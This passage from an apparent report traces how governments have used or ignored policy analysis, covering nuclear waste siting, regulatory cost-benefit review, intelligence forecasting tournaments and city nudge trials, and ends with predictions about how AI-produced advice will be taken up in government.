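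In December 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain and stop work at the other two sites. The expected cost of the studies had been rising, and one study was cheaper than three. Nevada also had less influence in Congress, with only two representatives, while the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State. Congress chose the site that the analysis had ranked first, but it might well have done so without any analysis. Members who wanted to spare Texas could cite the ranking even if it had not persuaded them.

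Nevada fought the Yucca Mountain repository for decades, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon it. The analysts had counted the effects on nearby towns, but their formula had no term for whether the state would accept the waste. They could have added one, but it would have been difficult to score because opposition depended partly on whether people thought the choice was fair, which depended on how the government made it.

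### What the practitioners concluded

Kahneman reportedly called the Israeli exercise an "abject failure", but the article he wrote with Lanir is more mixed. The readers' indifference to the numbers "greatly reduced his faith" in applying decision analysis, though he still thought the short list of events and probabilities was better than the usual intelligence essay. Lanir's faith was reduced because he had seen how much trouble the experts had with conditional probabilities, and he was right to worry about it. Both still thought that month-to-month changes in such estimates could be useful to a leader even if the estimates themselves were poor. Later forecasting programs in intelligence could test this idea.

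Rex Brown, the analyst who had used the method on his own hip, blamed his profession, in which he thought too many analysts served their method more than their client. He titled a 2005 article on the subject *The Operation Was a Success but the Patient Died*. The Israeli case gives him some support. Allon found the parts of the report designed around its reader helpful, such as its brevity and the arguments beside each judgment. The conditional probabilities, which came from decision theory, failed. Brown's diagnosis fits the nuclear waste case less well, because the analysts there answered the client's question in great detail, but the client also had other things to consider.

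Other decision analysts describe a healthier field. *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001* (Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner, 2002) compiles twelve years of published applications. The list shows that the work continued, but it is a biased sample, because analysts are more likely to write up projects that went well and clients seldom publish their side. Repeat business is slightly better evidence. North's *Publications & Research Papers* lists projects after the hurricane study on the risk of contaminating Mars (for NASA), wildfires, acid rain and nuclear waste. Government bodies evidently kept finding such advice worth having, though perhaps for reasons other than its effect on their decisions.

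A more convincing success came from Denver in the mid-1970s, where the police wanted a more powerful handgun bullet and community groups objected. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, used a method close to multiattribute utility analysis. They asked officials and members of the public how much weight to give to stopping an attacker, the severity of the wound and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts separately rated the available bullets on each. The combined judgments identified a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and caused no worse injuries, and the city council accepted it. The council had to decide soon, the experts could test what they were rating, and the people in the dispute had supplied the weights. The Energy Department's experts had to judge what would leak from untested rock over 100,000 years, and the people of Nevada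 had no comparable part in setting the weights.

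## Cost-benefit rules and forecasting programs, 1981 to 2026

Denver's city council and the Department of Energy each used decision analysis for a single dispute. Federal regulators have had to set out the costs and benefits of their major rules in writing since 1981, under seven presidents, whereas PPBS lasted about six years in many of the same agencies.

### The order and the office behind it

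Congress usually leaves the details of regulation to agencies. It might tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic emissions from refineries and leave the EPA to set the limits. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of each new major rule and, where the law allowed, to issue the rule only if the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with one requiring that the benefits "justify" the costs, which leaves more room for effects that nobody can price. Later presidents kept the requirement, and in 2025 President Trump extended White House review of rules to independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

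The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) enforces the order, which agencies could otherwise easily ignore. OIRA is part of OMB, the budget office that had ended PPBS in 1971. An agency sends OIRA its draft rule with the analysis and generally can't publish the rule until OIRA finishes its review. OIRA can accept the draft, negotiate changes or return it for more work. An agency head who disagrees must appeal to the president.

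In 2006, OIRA reviewed 600 rules in an average of 56 days, accepting 27% unchanged and 69% with changes (Hahn and Tetlock 2008, *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*). Agencies withdrew the other 4% or had submitted them improperly, so OIRA must have returned very few, if any. It probably didn't need to, because an agency that has spent years on a rule will usually accept some changes to avoid getting it back. The figures don't show how many of the changes came from economic analysis, because OIRA also passes on objections from other departments and protects the president's priorities.

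PPBS had nothing comparable, so an agency could send in a poor program memorandum and still get its budget. A regulator that hasn't done an analysis may be unable to issue its rule. Regulatory analysis is also more manageable, because the analyst studies one rule, whose main options someone has to draft anyway, and doesn't have to finish in time for the yearly budget. The review also gives every president some control over the agencies, whether the goal is more regulation or less. The Pentagon's process lasted for a similar reason.

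### The quality of the analyses

Much of the evidence that Hahn and Tetlock review comes from checklists. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley checked 74 analyses of American environmental rules, and Andrea Renda did much the same for 70 analyses by the European Commission, which had introduced a similar requirement.

| Share of analyses with a best estimate of | United States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
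| Total costs | 65% | 19% |
| Total benefits | 22% | 13% |
| Net benefits | 12% | 13% |

Another fifth of the American analyses gave a range for net benefits, but 69% gave no figure at all, even though producing one is the purpose of a cost-benefit analysis. Sometimes nobody knew enough to estimate it, but other gaps are harder to excuse. Two analyses counted the lives a rule would save but did not multiply them by the standard dollar value. Eleven left out at least some of the costs of the alternatives, although the agency already had a cost model for the industry.

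The analyses also hardly improved. Those written before the end of 1990 included an average of 30.0 of the 76 items on a checklist, and later ones included 30.5. A checklist can mislead, since a bad estimate scores higher than a good explanation of why no estimate is possible. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, which used a nine-member team to score analyses from 0 to 5 on several criteria, found that average quality was somewhat better than in earlier scorecards but still not high. OIRA could make agencies write analyses but had much less success in getting them to write good ones, as Schick would have expected.

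### The effect on rules

If White House review stopped the worst rules, the rejected ones should have cost far more per life saved than the accepted ones. Scott Farrow tested this with 69 rules proposed between 1967 and 1991 and found that the rejected rules were only slightly more expensive. Among 79 final rules in another collection, the cost of saving one life ran from $100,000, for childproof cigarette lighters, to more than $100 billion, for a rule on solid waste. The spread was wider after 1986 than before. A government that used its analyses to decide where to spend money on safety would have narrowed it. (The law sometimes prevents this. The EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, for example.)

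Farrow's test would miss an important deterrent effect. If agencies drop their worst ideas because they expect trouble at OIRA, the rules that reach the White House will all look fairly similar. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrence could be the requirement's most valuable effect. They may be right, but statistics on proposed rules would look much the same without any deterrence.

The best evidence that analysis can change a rule comes from leaded gasoline. When the Reagan administration took office in 1981, it meant to eliminate a rule that limited lead in fuel. EPA analysts then estimated what a tighter limit would do over four years, in 1983 dollars:

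| Effect of less lead | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | benefit of more than $18 billion |
| Less wear on exhausts and spark plugs, fewer oil changes | benefit of about $3 billion |
| Less medical treatment and remedial teaching for children | benefit of almost $2 billion |
| Less damage to catalysts that clean exhaust gases | benefit of about $0.6 billion |
| Refiners' costs | cost of less than $2 billion |

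Even without the blood pressure estimate, which was by far the largest, the benefits would still be nearly three times the costs. The analysts also found that letting refiners save up credits for early reductions would cut the cost by another $200 million. Christopher DeMuth, who was in charge of reviewing the rule at OMB, later said the analysis had "persuaded everyone" that lead did far more harm than they'd thought. DeMuth had some reason to praise the process, but the administration did adopt a much tighter limit than the one it had planned to scrap.

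It is harder to say how typical this was. Economists who had worked on twelve EPA rules told Richard Morgenstern that analysis had lowered costs in all twelve and raised benefits in five, but they were judging their own work. Some also said that analysis helped with details, such as how strict a limit should be, but seldom led anyone to consider a completely different solution.

The requirement can be worthwhile even if it changes few rules. Hahn and Tetlock put the cost of analysing and reviewing a major rule at about $720,000, or $72 million a year for a hundred rules. A single billion-dollar improvement every fourteen years would cover that.

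### Which benefits count

The requirement still applies in 2026, but the EPA said on January 12 that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, or soot. The statement appeared in its analysis for a rule on new gas turbines. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) notes that long-term exposure to these pollutants is linked to asthma, heart and lung disease and early death. Leaving out these benefits is a large omission, because EPA air rules accounted for about half of all the benefits that OMB could add up for major federal rules in the decade to 2006.

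Suppose a rule costs industry $200 million a year, saves $50 million in fuel and prevents 100 early deaths, which the agency used to value at $10 million each. The old analysis would show benefits of $1,050 million against costs of $200 million. The new one gives the pollution in tons instead of dollars, so the dollar benefits fall to $50 million, and repealing the rule seems to save $150 million a year.

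The EPA argues that its earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions are much lower. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) said not monetizing a health effect isn't the same as not considering it. The agency said it would resume monetizing health effects once updated models met "rigorous" standards. The concern about uncertainty is legitimate. When OMB compared forecasts with results for 47 older rules, agencies had overestimated benefits more often than underestimated them, though a later study found that small changes in the choice of rules could reverse such conclusions.

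But an agency that is unsure of a number can give a range, as Enthoven did for McNamara. Under President Biden, the EPA estimated that its proposed soot standard would bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to Newsday. Even if that figure were seventy times too high, the standard's benefits would still roughly equal its costs. Leaving a benefit blank counts it as zero in the dollar total, which is much harder to defend than a wide range. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also objects that the EPA is attacking peer-reviewed methods it had used for decades.

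The law professor Dan Farber has made the same kind of complaint about repeals. In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026), he calls the huge savings the EPA claims from repealing environmental rules "a house of cards", and in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), he argues that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they roll back.

Presidents of both parties have adjusted the method. In 2023 Biden's OMB lowered the recommended discount rate to 2%, and in 2025 Trump restored the older guidance, which used 3% and 7%. A benefit of $1,000 fifty years from now is worth $372 today at 2%, $228 at 3% and $34 at 7%, so a low rate favours rules with distant benefits, such as climate rules. Economists can defend any of these rates, but each president chose the guidance that suited their policies. An office that answers to the president can make agencies do the analysis, but it can't easily stop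 the president from deciding how they do it. Hahn and Tetlock suggested giving the work to an independent body modelled on the Federal Reserve, but Congress has not created one.

The requirement still matters enough for people to seek exemptions. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) quotes two analysts at the Tax Law Center who think OIRA's analysis gives little useful guidance on such rules. They have a point, since moving a dollar from one household to another barely changes net benefits, and the main question is which household should have it.

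### Forecasting for the intelligence agencies

Hahn and Tetlock also proposed using prediction markets to estimate the effects of a rule. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. For a regulation, the government would issue one contract that pays according to the net benefits if it adopts the rule, and another that pays the same way if it doesn't. The difference in price would be the market's estimate of the rule's effect. That estimate could be misleading if officials might adopt the rule only when the economy is strong, because traders would price the strong economy into the first contract. The government could avoid this by deciding at random some of the time, but few ministers would want to explain a random decision to voters.

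American intelligence agencies tried the simpler method of asking people to forecast events. In 2010 their research agency, IARPA, helped launch a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where officials traded points instead of money. The market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. In 2011 a public tournament began, also paid for by IARPA. Teams of researchers recruited volunteers, asked them for the probabilities of events such as a North Korean nuclear test, and competed to find the best way to combine the answers.

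The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (not the economist Paul Tetlock, who wrote with Hahn). They trained volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened before, put some of them in teams, and gave more weight to people with the best records, whom they called superforecasters. They also pushed the average forecast away from 50%. If several people with different information each think an event is 70% likely, their combined information should usually support a higher figure. One formula for this is:

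adjusted forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1 that the researchers estimate from past questions. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Lanir and Kahneman had found their experts' probabilities much too close to 50%, and the formula is one way to correct for that.

The tournament scored forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores were better. In the simplest version, a forecast of 84% scores 0.03 if the event happens and 0.71 if it doesn't. According to *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second.

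Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the classified market's forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, and that the tournament's were more accurate still. The comparison with traditional reports is rough, because many of them say "likely" or "possible" and researchers have to infer a probability from the words. Both programs also asked only questions that would have a clear answer by a fixed date. Still, the programs gave the agencies better evidence of accuracy than the decision analysts of the 1970s had.

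### Why the forecasts stayed out of the reports

The agencies hardly used the forecasts. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market over its lifetime, and nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts like the tournament's into a finished report. The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

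Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programs. They asked how future forecasting programs could get past the research stage and sorted the answers by the obstacles that they implied:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' incentives | 60% |
| Decision makers' lack of interest | 56% |
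| Too little awareness of the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Analysts had little to gain from citing the market, and some had reason to dislike it because it counted junior and senior analysts' forecasts equally and because numerical forecasts would leave a record of who had been wrong. One analyst admitted not knowing that the market had any value and thought it was for "people who were bored".

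The low figure for transparency may be misleading, because interviewees were suggesting remedies and started with what seemed most urgent. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know how the method worked. One said readers struggled with a probability if they didn't know the reasoning behind it. The programs had not systematically collected the forecasters' reasons.

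Another interviewee thought that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. The Israeli official who dismissed a ten-point increase in the risk of war had reacted similarly. A change of that size did reverse the choice in the flood example, but that was easy to see because the analysis listed the options and their costs. Most of the intelligence forecasts came without options, so a minister who read that the chance of a coup had doubled still had to work out what to do differently.

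Many interviewees thought the programs needed a senior champion who would ask to see the crowd's forecast and could pay for it. Marvin and Rouse had found something similar about agency heads in the 1960s. Of those asked, 60% said analysts should have to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement. Others feared that analysts would do this only to comply with the rule. The experience of regulators supports both views, since a mandate has kept cost-benefit analysis going for 45 years, but many of the analyses left out the net benefits.

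Britain's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, started in 2020 and is run from the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Forecasters use public information, so officials without access to secret networks can take part. This is closer to what the American interviewees wanted. Of the 18 who gave an opinion, nine preferred an unclassified platform and six wanted both classified and unclassified ones. Being run from the Cabinet Office may also help with the problem of ownership. The Economist reported in 2021 that about 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. But wide participation does not ensure influence, since the American market had more than three times as many forecasters and still barely affected what decision makers read.

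### Experiments on officials

Interviews can show what officials believe is holding them back. Two groups of economists instead measured what officials did after they received good evidence.

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages, such as a simpler letter asking drivers to pay overdue fines. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. Conditions for using the evidence were nearly ideal, because the changes were cheap, each city had produced the evidence itself, and its staff had cleared legal and political obstacles before the trial began.

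Over a year starting in March 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved and found that the cities had adopted a tested message in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. The trial results seemed to matter surprisingly little. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse.

What mattered much more was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial:

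| | Trials | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| City created the message for the trial | 52 | 6 (12%) |

The researchers had asked 118 people, many of them academics or nudge specialists, to predict this gap, and their average guess was 11 percentage points. The actual gap was 55. It was just as wide for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and it persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has someone whose job is to send it, and that person can easily change the wording. When the message was new, nobody had that job once the trial ended, and the cities that didn't adopt it sent nothing.

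The cities had not created new messages at random, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, though the gap hardly changed when the researchers controlled for many such differences. The finding about evidence is less certain. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest. With about 24 trials in each group, the margin of error on that 21-point difference is about 25 points either way. Evidence may have made no difference, or it may have made the 36-point difference that forecasters expected.

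If the cities had adopted every effective message, they would have improved the outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, assuming the effects lasted. They actually gained about 0.9. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Brazil, run with a national association of municipalities at its 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on research into tax reminder letters, where a local instructor explained the findings and handed out a short summary. About 38% of those invited came. The other 937 mayors received no invitation.

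Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had received invitations telephoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 32% used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. To estimate this effect, the researchers took the difference between everyone invited and everyone not invited, about 4 points, and divided it by the share who attended. They didn't compare mayors who came with mayors who didn't, because keener mayors were more likely to come.

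The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20 points. Interviewers got almost the same figure from finance officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers. A reminder letter is cheap and offends few voters, so it is an unusually easy policy to adopt. Even so, this looks like instrumental use, because a single session seems to have changed what some governments did more than a year later.

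In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a program for young children would raise test scores, then offered to sell them the result of a real study. On average, the officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 for the result. After seeing a result, they typically moved their estimates a bit more than a third of the way towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies, though less than statistical theory would recommend, and about a quarter didn't change their minds at all. On average, they were no more receptive to results that confirmed what they already believed than to results that didn't.

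The mayors could order a new letter, whereas the American trials mostly involved department staff, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Existing routines may also have helped in Brazil. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the research had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent reminders, though they caution that another model could explain the pattern.

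## Why analysis went unused, and what each explanation predicts for AI

American cities did not adopt most of the messages they had tested themselves, which is hard to explain if governments neglect analysis because it costs too much or offends someone. Since the 1950s, writers have offered seven main explanations for unused analysis, with different implications for AI. AI should largely solve the problem if skilled analysts were too scarce, but faster analysis will change much less if officials couldn't agree on what they wanted.

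### The explanations

One explanation is that analysis was too hard and too few people could do it. Novick and Wildavsky each made a version of this argument about PPBS. Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, found that model builders and users had different purposes, and that users had too little training to know what they were buying. According to *Implementation*, a chapter on getting models used, a model's need for data is often a much bigger nuisance than its inaccuracy.

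Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, thought the difficulty was more fundamental than a shortage of skill. He imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy. Under the formal method, this official would list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. The official would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing controls, and choose the one that achieved the most. Alternatively, the official could aim for level prices, consider employment and a few other goals, and disregard the rest.

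On this view, officials choose their values and their policies together. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of Lindblom's article, says that his test of a good policy is whether people agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to a shared objective. In the flood example, shopkeepers and the finance ministry might both accept the low bank on wide foundations, the shopkeepers because it protects their shops and the ministry because it postpones spending. An analyst could destroy that agreement by asking them to settle how much weight to give poor households' losses. Each group could also see from the weight how much its own losses count, so a group that comes out badly would have a reason to attack the study.

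Jonathan Bendor concluded in *Incrementalism* (2015) that Lindblom's criticism has held up well. Since 1959, the evidence has grown stronger for its two main parts, the limits of individual reasoning and the effect of conflicting preferences.

Schick blamed budget routines and deadlines. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) similarly argues that governments benefit from AI only if they also change their routines, structures and culture, however good the model is. The article draws on other people's research and reports no new data, so it is better evidence of what specialists in digital government believe than of what happens in ministries.

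Marvin and Rouse put the most weight on whether the head of an agency wanted analysis. Kraemer and King, in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*, reached a similar conclusion by studying models that had lasted in federal agencies. Some modeled the whole economy, and others were microsimulations, which apply a proposed tax or benefit rule to each household in a large sample and add up the results. Success depended partly on the means to build models, but more on whether bureaucrats and politicians wanted the results. Because Kraemer and King studied successes, they could not show that the failed models had lacked this demand. *Implementation* warns that if analysts work through a single contact in an agency, that person may be promoted before the model is ready, and then nobody will use it.

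Leaders can also ask for analysis without meaning to use it. Martha Feldman and James March argued this in a 1981 paper, writing that organisations "ask for reports and do not read them" (summarised and quoted in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, 2012). Gathering a lot of information makes a manager look competent, and a thick file makes a decision look sound even if nobody has read it. Managers also know that others will judge them with hindsight, so they collect more than they can use in case someone later asks whether they considered a particular risk. The people who collect the information are usually not the people who use it, and they may care more about volume than relevance.

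Carol Weiss thought researchers were looking for their influence in the wrong place. The usual distinction between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use owes a great deal to her work, as National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) acknowledges. Her 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists what has to be true before a study changes a decision directly:

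- Officials face a definite decision.
- Someone has the authority to make it.
- The issue depends at least partly on information.
- Someone has identified what information is missing.
- The research supplies it in terms that fit the choice.
- The findings are clear and well supported.
- They arrive while officials are working on the issue.
- Officials can understand them.
- They don't go against strong political interests.

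If each of the nine conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all nine would hold at once only 13% of the time. The real conditions aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows why a good study so often has no direct effect. Weiss thought research more often works by "enlightenment", as its ideas spread over the years and change how officials understand the problem. She didn't assume this was an improvement, since wrong ideas also spread, and sensational ones spread especially well. Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"*, also suspects that this conceptual use is far more common than direct use. This explanation is the hardest to disprove, because almost any change in official thinking could owe something to research.

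Finally, the analysis may often have been wrong, in which case officials did well to ignore it. Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, made this case to a computing conference in New York in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (1968). She had watched aerospace companies sell California the methods they used on missiles. She argued that a welfare system, unlike a missile system, has no clear boundary. An analyst can include the failings of schools, hospitals and employers or look only at the failings of individuals, and the size of the contract usually determines how much the analyst includes. Analysts measured what they could count, nobody properly evaluated the results, and the reports recommended more studies.

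Hoos relied on her own reading and observation, without a count of good and bad studies. She also called the studies "a handy political tool", which is close to what Feldman and March argued thirteen years later. In her book on the subject, excerpted as Hoos (1972), *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, she saw little prospect of improvement. Andersen (1981), in *Why Mathematical Models of Public Policy Issues Often Don't Work*, gave a narrower reason to distrust complex models of society. These models depend on five kinds of assumption, at least two of which come from theory instead of observation, so an opponent in a political debate can reject their forecasts as evidence.

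### How the explanations fit the cases

All seven explanations fit some of the cases since 1961, and all seven fail on at least one:

| Explanation | Fits well | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard, too few analysts | Civilian program budgets, which agencies had about seven months to prepare | Intelligence forecasts: the agencies had skilled forecasters and hardly cited them |
| Threatened interests and disputed goals | Nuclear waste siting; the union's defeat of new hours for New York fire companies | City message trials: little opposition, but low adoption |
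| Routines and deadlines | City message trials, where adoption depended on existing messages | San Francisco's housing model, which had no budget deadline |
| Leaders did not ask | The Pentagon analysts' loss of influence after McNamara | Israel in 1975 and NOAA from 2002, where leaders wanted the work |
| Information as a signal | Program memoranda that met the rules and changed little | The leaded gasoline analysis, which reversed a planned policy |
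| Slow change in ideas | The Pentagon's shared pool of information | Safety rules, whose cost per life saved varied more after 1986 than before |
| Analysis was often wrong | Hurricane seeding | Intelligence forecasts, which were more accurate than the reports that left them out |

The Israeli report is the strongest evidence against the idea that better analysts would have been enough. Lanir and Kahneman quickly gave a short report to a minister who had asked for one, but its probabilities had no visible effect on Israel's policy.

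Demand from the top was present in most of the cases where analysis changed something important, but it is not enough by itself. McNamara wanted the missile defence studies, and New York's mayor had to choose which fire companies to close. The Brazilian mayors are an exception because researchers approached them, though existing routines there may have partly substituted for demand from a leader.

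Conflict over goals rarely stopped people from producing or reading analysis. The nuclear waste study, for example, had many careful readers, and they fought over it. Across the whole record, leaders and routines seem to largely determine whether officials see analysis regularly, while interests and disputed goals seem to determine how often it changes their minds. Skill and accuracy mattered most in the civilian agencies and the urban renewal models, where much of the work was poor. But officials didn't reliably ignore bad analysis. New York relied on response-time formulas even though nobody had measured how they related to lives and property lost.

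### What AI changes

AI most directly relieves the shortage of analysts. A current system can search the research on flood damage, build the decision tree, write code to test it under thousands of assumptions and draft the memo to the minister, often within hours. Xavier cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as evidence of large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and scientific reasoning, which cover much of the technical side of policy analysis. The report, published in February, also called progress "jagged" because leading systems could do very difficult work but could still fail at some counting tasks or at recovering from a mistake in a long task. Systems have improved since then, but a ministry would still be wise to check their calculations.

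Lower cost matters more for some decisions than for others. A study is worth buying if its chance of changing the decision, multiplied by the gain when it does, is more than its price. Suppose a town council is about to spend £200,000 on drains, and a study has a 10% chance of finding a plan that is £50,000 better. The study is worth £5,000, so the council should not pay a consultant £20,000 for it but should pay £200 for an AI system's version.

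The price of analysis was never much of an obstacle for the largest decisions, such as major regulations. Cheap analysis should therefore spread most among small decisions that nobody used to analyse. Weiss noticed that when a study directly changed a decision, the decision was usually minor.

An AI system can finish a study before the budget closes, which removes one of Schick's obstacles. It can also clean up old records, a job that took the New York fire analysts months, but it can't recover what nobody recorded, such as how long firefighters took to get water onto a fire.

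AI should help with four of the nine conditions on Weiss's list: identifying the missing information, fitting it to the choice, delivering it in time and making it understandable. If AI made those four certain and left the other five at 80% each, the chance of a direct effect would rise from 13% to 33%, so about two-thirds of studies would still have no direct effect.

Better forecasts may matter less than expected. In the flood example, the wide foundations are the cheapest choice whenever the chance of a heavy rise is between about 17% and 75%. The ministry's initial estimate is 30%. If an AI forecaster is equally likely to report 20% or 40%, the ministry will build the wide foundations either way, so the forecast has no value for this decision.

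A sharper forecaster might be equally likely to report 10% or 50%. At 10% the ministry switches to the plain bank, with an expected cost of £55 million, and at 50% it keeps the wide foundations, with an expected cost of £85 million. The average expected cost is £70 million, compared with £73 million without the forecast. Even a perfect forecast would save only £15 million on average. These savings are well worth having, but the ministry gets them only if the forecaster is good enough to move the estimate past a switching value and the minister knows where the switching values are.

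An AI system could easily meet the same indifference if it only matched the accuracy of the American intelligence agencies' crowd forecasts. Setting out the options and showing which forecasts would change the choice would add something the crowd didn't offer.

The quality of the analysis as a whole is harder to assess. An AI system could supply most of the information missing from American regulatory analyses in an afternoon. That would be an improvement where an agency had been careless, but where nobody knows the answer, any figure the system invented would look just like the well-founded ones beside it. Scores on checklists like Hahn and Dudley's will probably rise a lot, so they will become a worse guide to quality.

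The gains that Xavier cites also came in fields where someone can often check an answer quickly. A programmer can run a program to see whether it crashes, but it may take decades to learn whether a flood defence was the right choice. Hoos complained that systems analysts learned little from earlier studies because nobody evaluated them, and AI developers face much the same problem with policy advice.

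### What AI leaves in place

Bendor's two findings about Lindblom's criticism have different implications for AI. AI can largely overcome the limits of individual reasoning, since it can compare far more options than any official, but it doesn't make people want the same things. It can show the best flood defence for every possible weight on poor households' losses, but someone still has to choose the weight, and the people who lose from that choice will object.

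Officials also have to answer for what they decide. Yu and Talwalkar interviewed four people from public health and welfare, one of whom said that when a person makes a mistake, the organisation can usually give a reason, such as a failure to check something. A mistake by an algorithm is harder to explain. An interviewee from the legal profession made a similar complaint about scores that predict reoffending, because a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert but not a score. A minister would have the same difficulty explaining an algorithm's mistake to a parliamentary committee.

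Some interviewees were more positive about chatbots because they could ask them follow-up questions. Asking questions helps an official understand the advice, but if the advice is bad, the official still has no one else to hold responsible. Xavier argues that a government can't pass its public responsibility to a supplier. Where senior officials don't make clear who is responsible, Xavier expects organisations to alternate between using AI too little and experimenting without control.

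Analysts also have little control over political timing. A government becomes willing to act after a flood, before an election or when money runs out. AI can help by having the analysis ready at that moment, but it can't make the moment come sooner. Weiss also thought that once politicians had taken a position for reasons of interest or ideology, research was unlikely to change their minds, though they would gladly use it to argue for that position.

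Ministers' attention may even become scarcer. Suppose a minister can read 50 pages in an evening and receives 100. If AI helps officials send 500, the share the minister reads falls from half to a tenth, even if every page is better. AI can also reduce the 500 pages to five, but then the choice of what to leave out matters more than almost anything in the omitted material, and the minister won't see that choice.

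Fast AI analysis could also undermine the signal that Feldman and March described. A thick file was reassuring partly because it took people a long time to produce. Once everyone knows that a system can write 300 pages overnight, they can't judge from a file's length how much care went into the decision. Officials who want to look rational will need something AI can't easily supply, such as a respected expert's signature or a public inquiry.

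### Seven predictions

If the record since 1961 is a good guide, governments' use of AI advice should follow these patterns:

| Prediction | Basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials use AI heavily for drafting and summaries, but it seldom changes top decisions | Disputed goals; Weiss's conditions | In a representative sample of cabinet-level decisions, AI analysis changed the chosen option more than one time in five |
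| Regular use follows leaders' demand | PPBS surveys; lasting federal models | Use is just as high where the head never asks for it, or holds steady after an enthusiastic head leaves |
| Requirements to use AI analysis mostly produce paperwork | Program memoranda; regulatory analyses | Offices under a requirement make different choices, or get better results, than similar offices without one |
| Defence ministries take up AI advice sooner than civilian ones | Wildavsky's favourable conditions | Civilian ministries of similar size reach the same level of regular use first |
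| Every side of a dispute produces more analysis, and the dispute doesn't shrink | Disputed goals; information as a weapon | The sides' estimates move closer together as they use more AI |
| AI advice has most effect where a routine already exists | Budget routines; city message trials | Offices adopt AI proposals for new activities as often as proposals to adjust existing ones |
| Departments that share an AI system start to describe problems in the same way | Slow change in ideas | Their documents stay as varied as those of departments that don't use it |

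The one-in-five threshold for top decisions is arbitrary, but anyone testing the prediction needs to set some threshold in advance. Otherwise believers in AI and sceptics can each decide afterwards how many cases are enough to prove it. The test also requires records of what ministers intended before they saw the analysis, which governments rarely keep or publish.

The prediction about top decisions is especially useful because the shortage-of-analysts explanation predicts the opposite. If analysis went unused for lack of skill, important decisions should start to change within a few years of ministries getting good AI systems. The change should also be largest in civilian ministries, which had the fewest analysts, so the prediction about defence would fail too.

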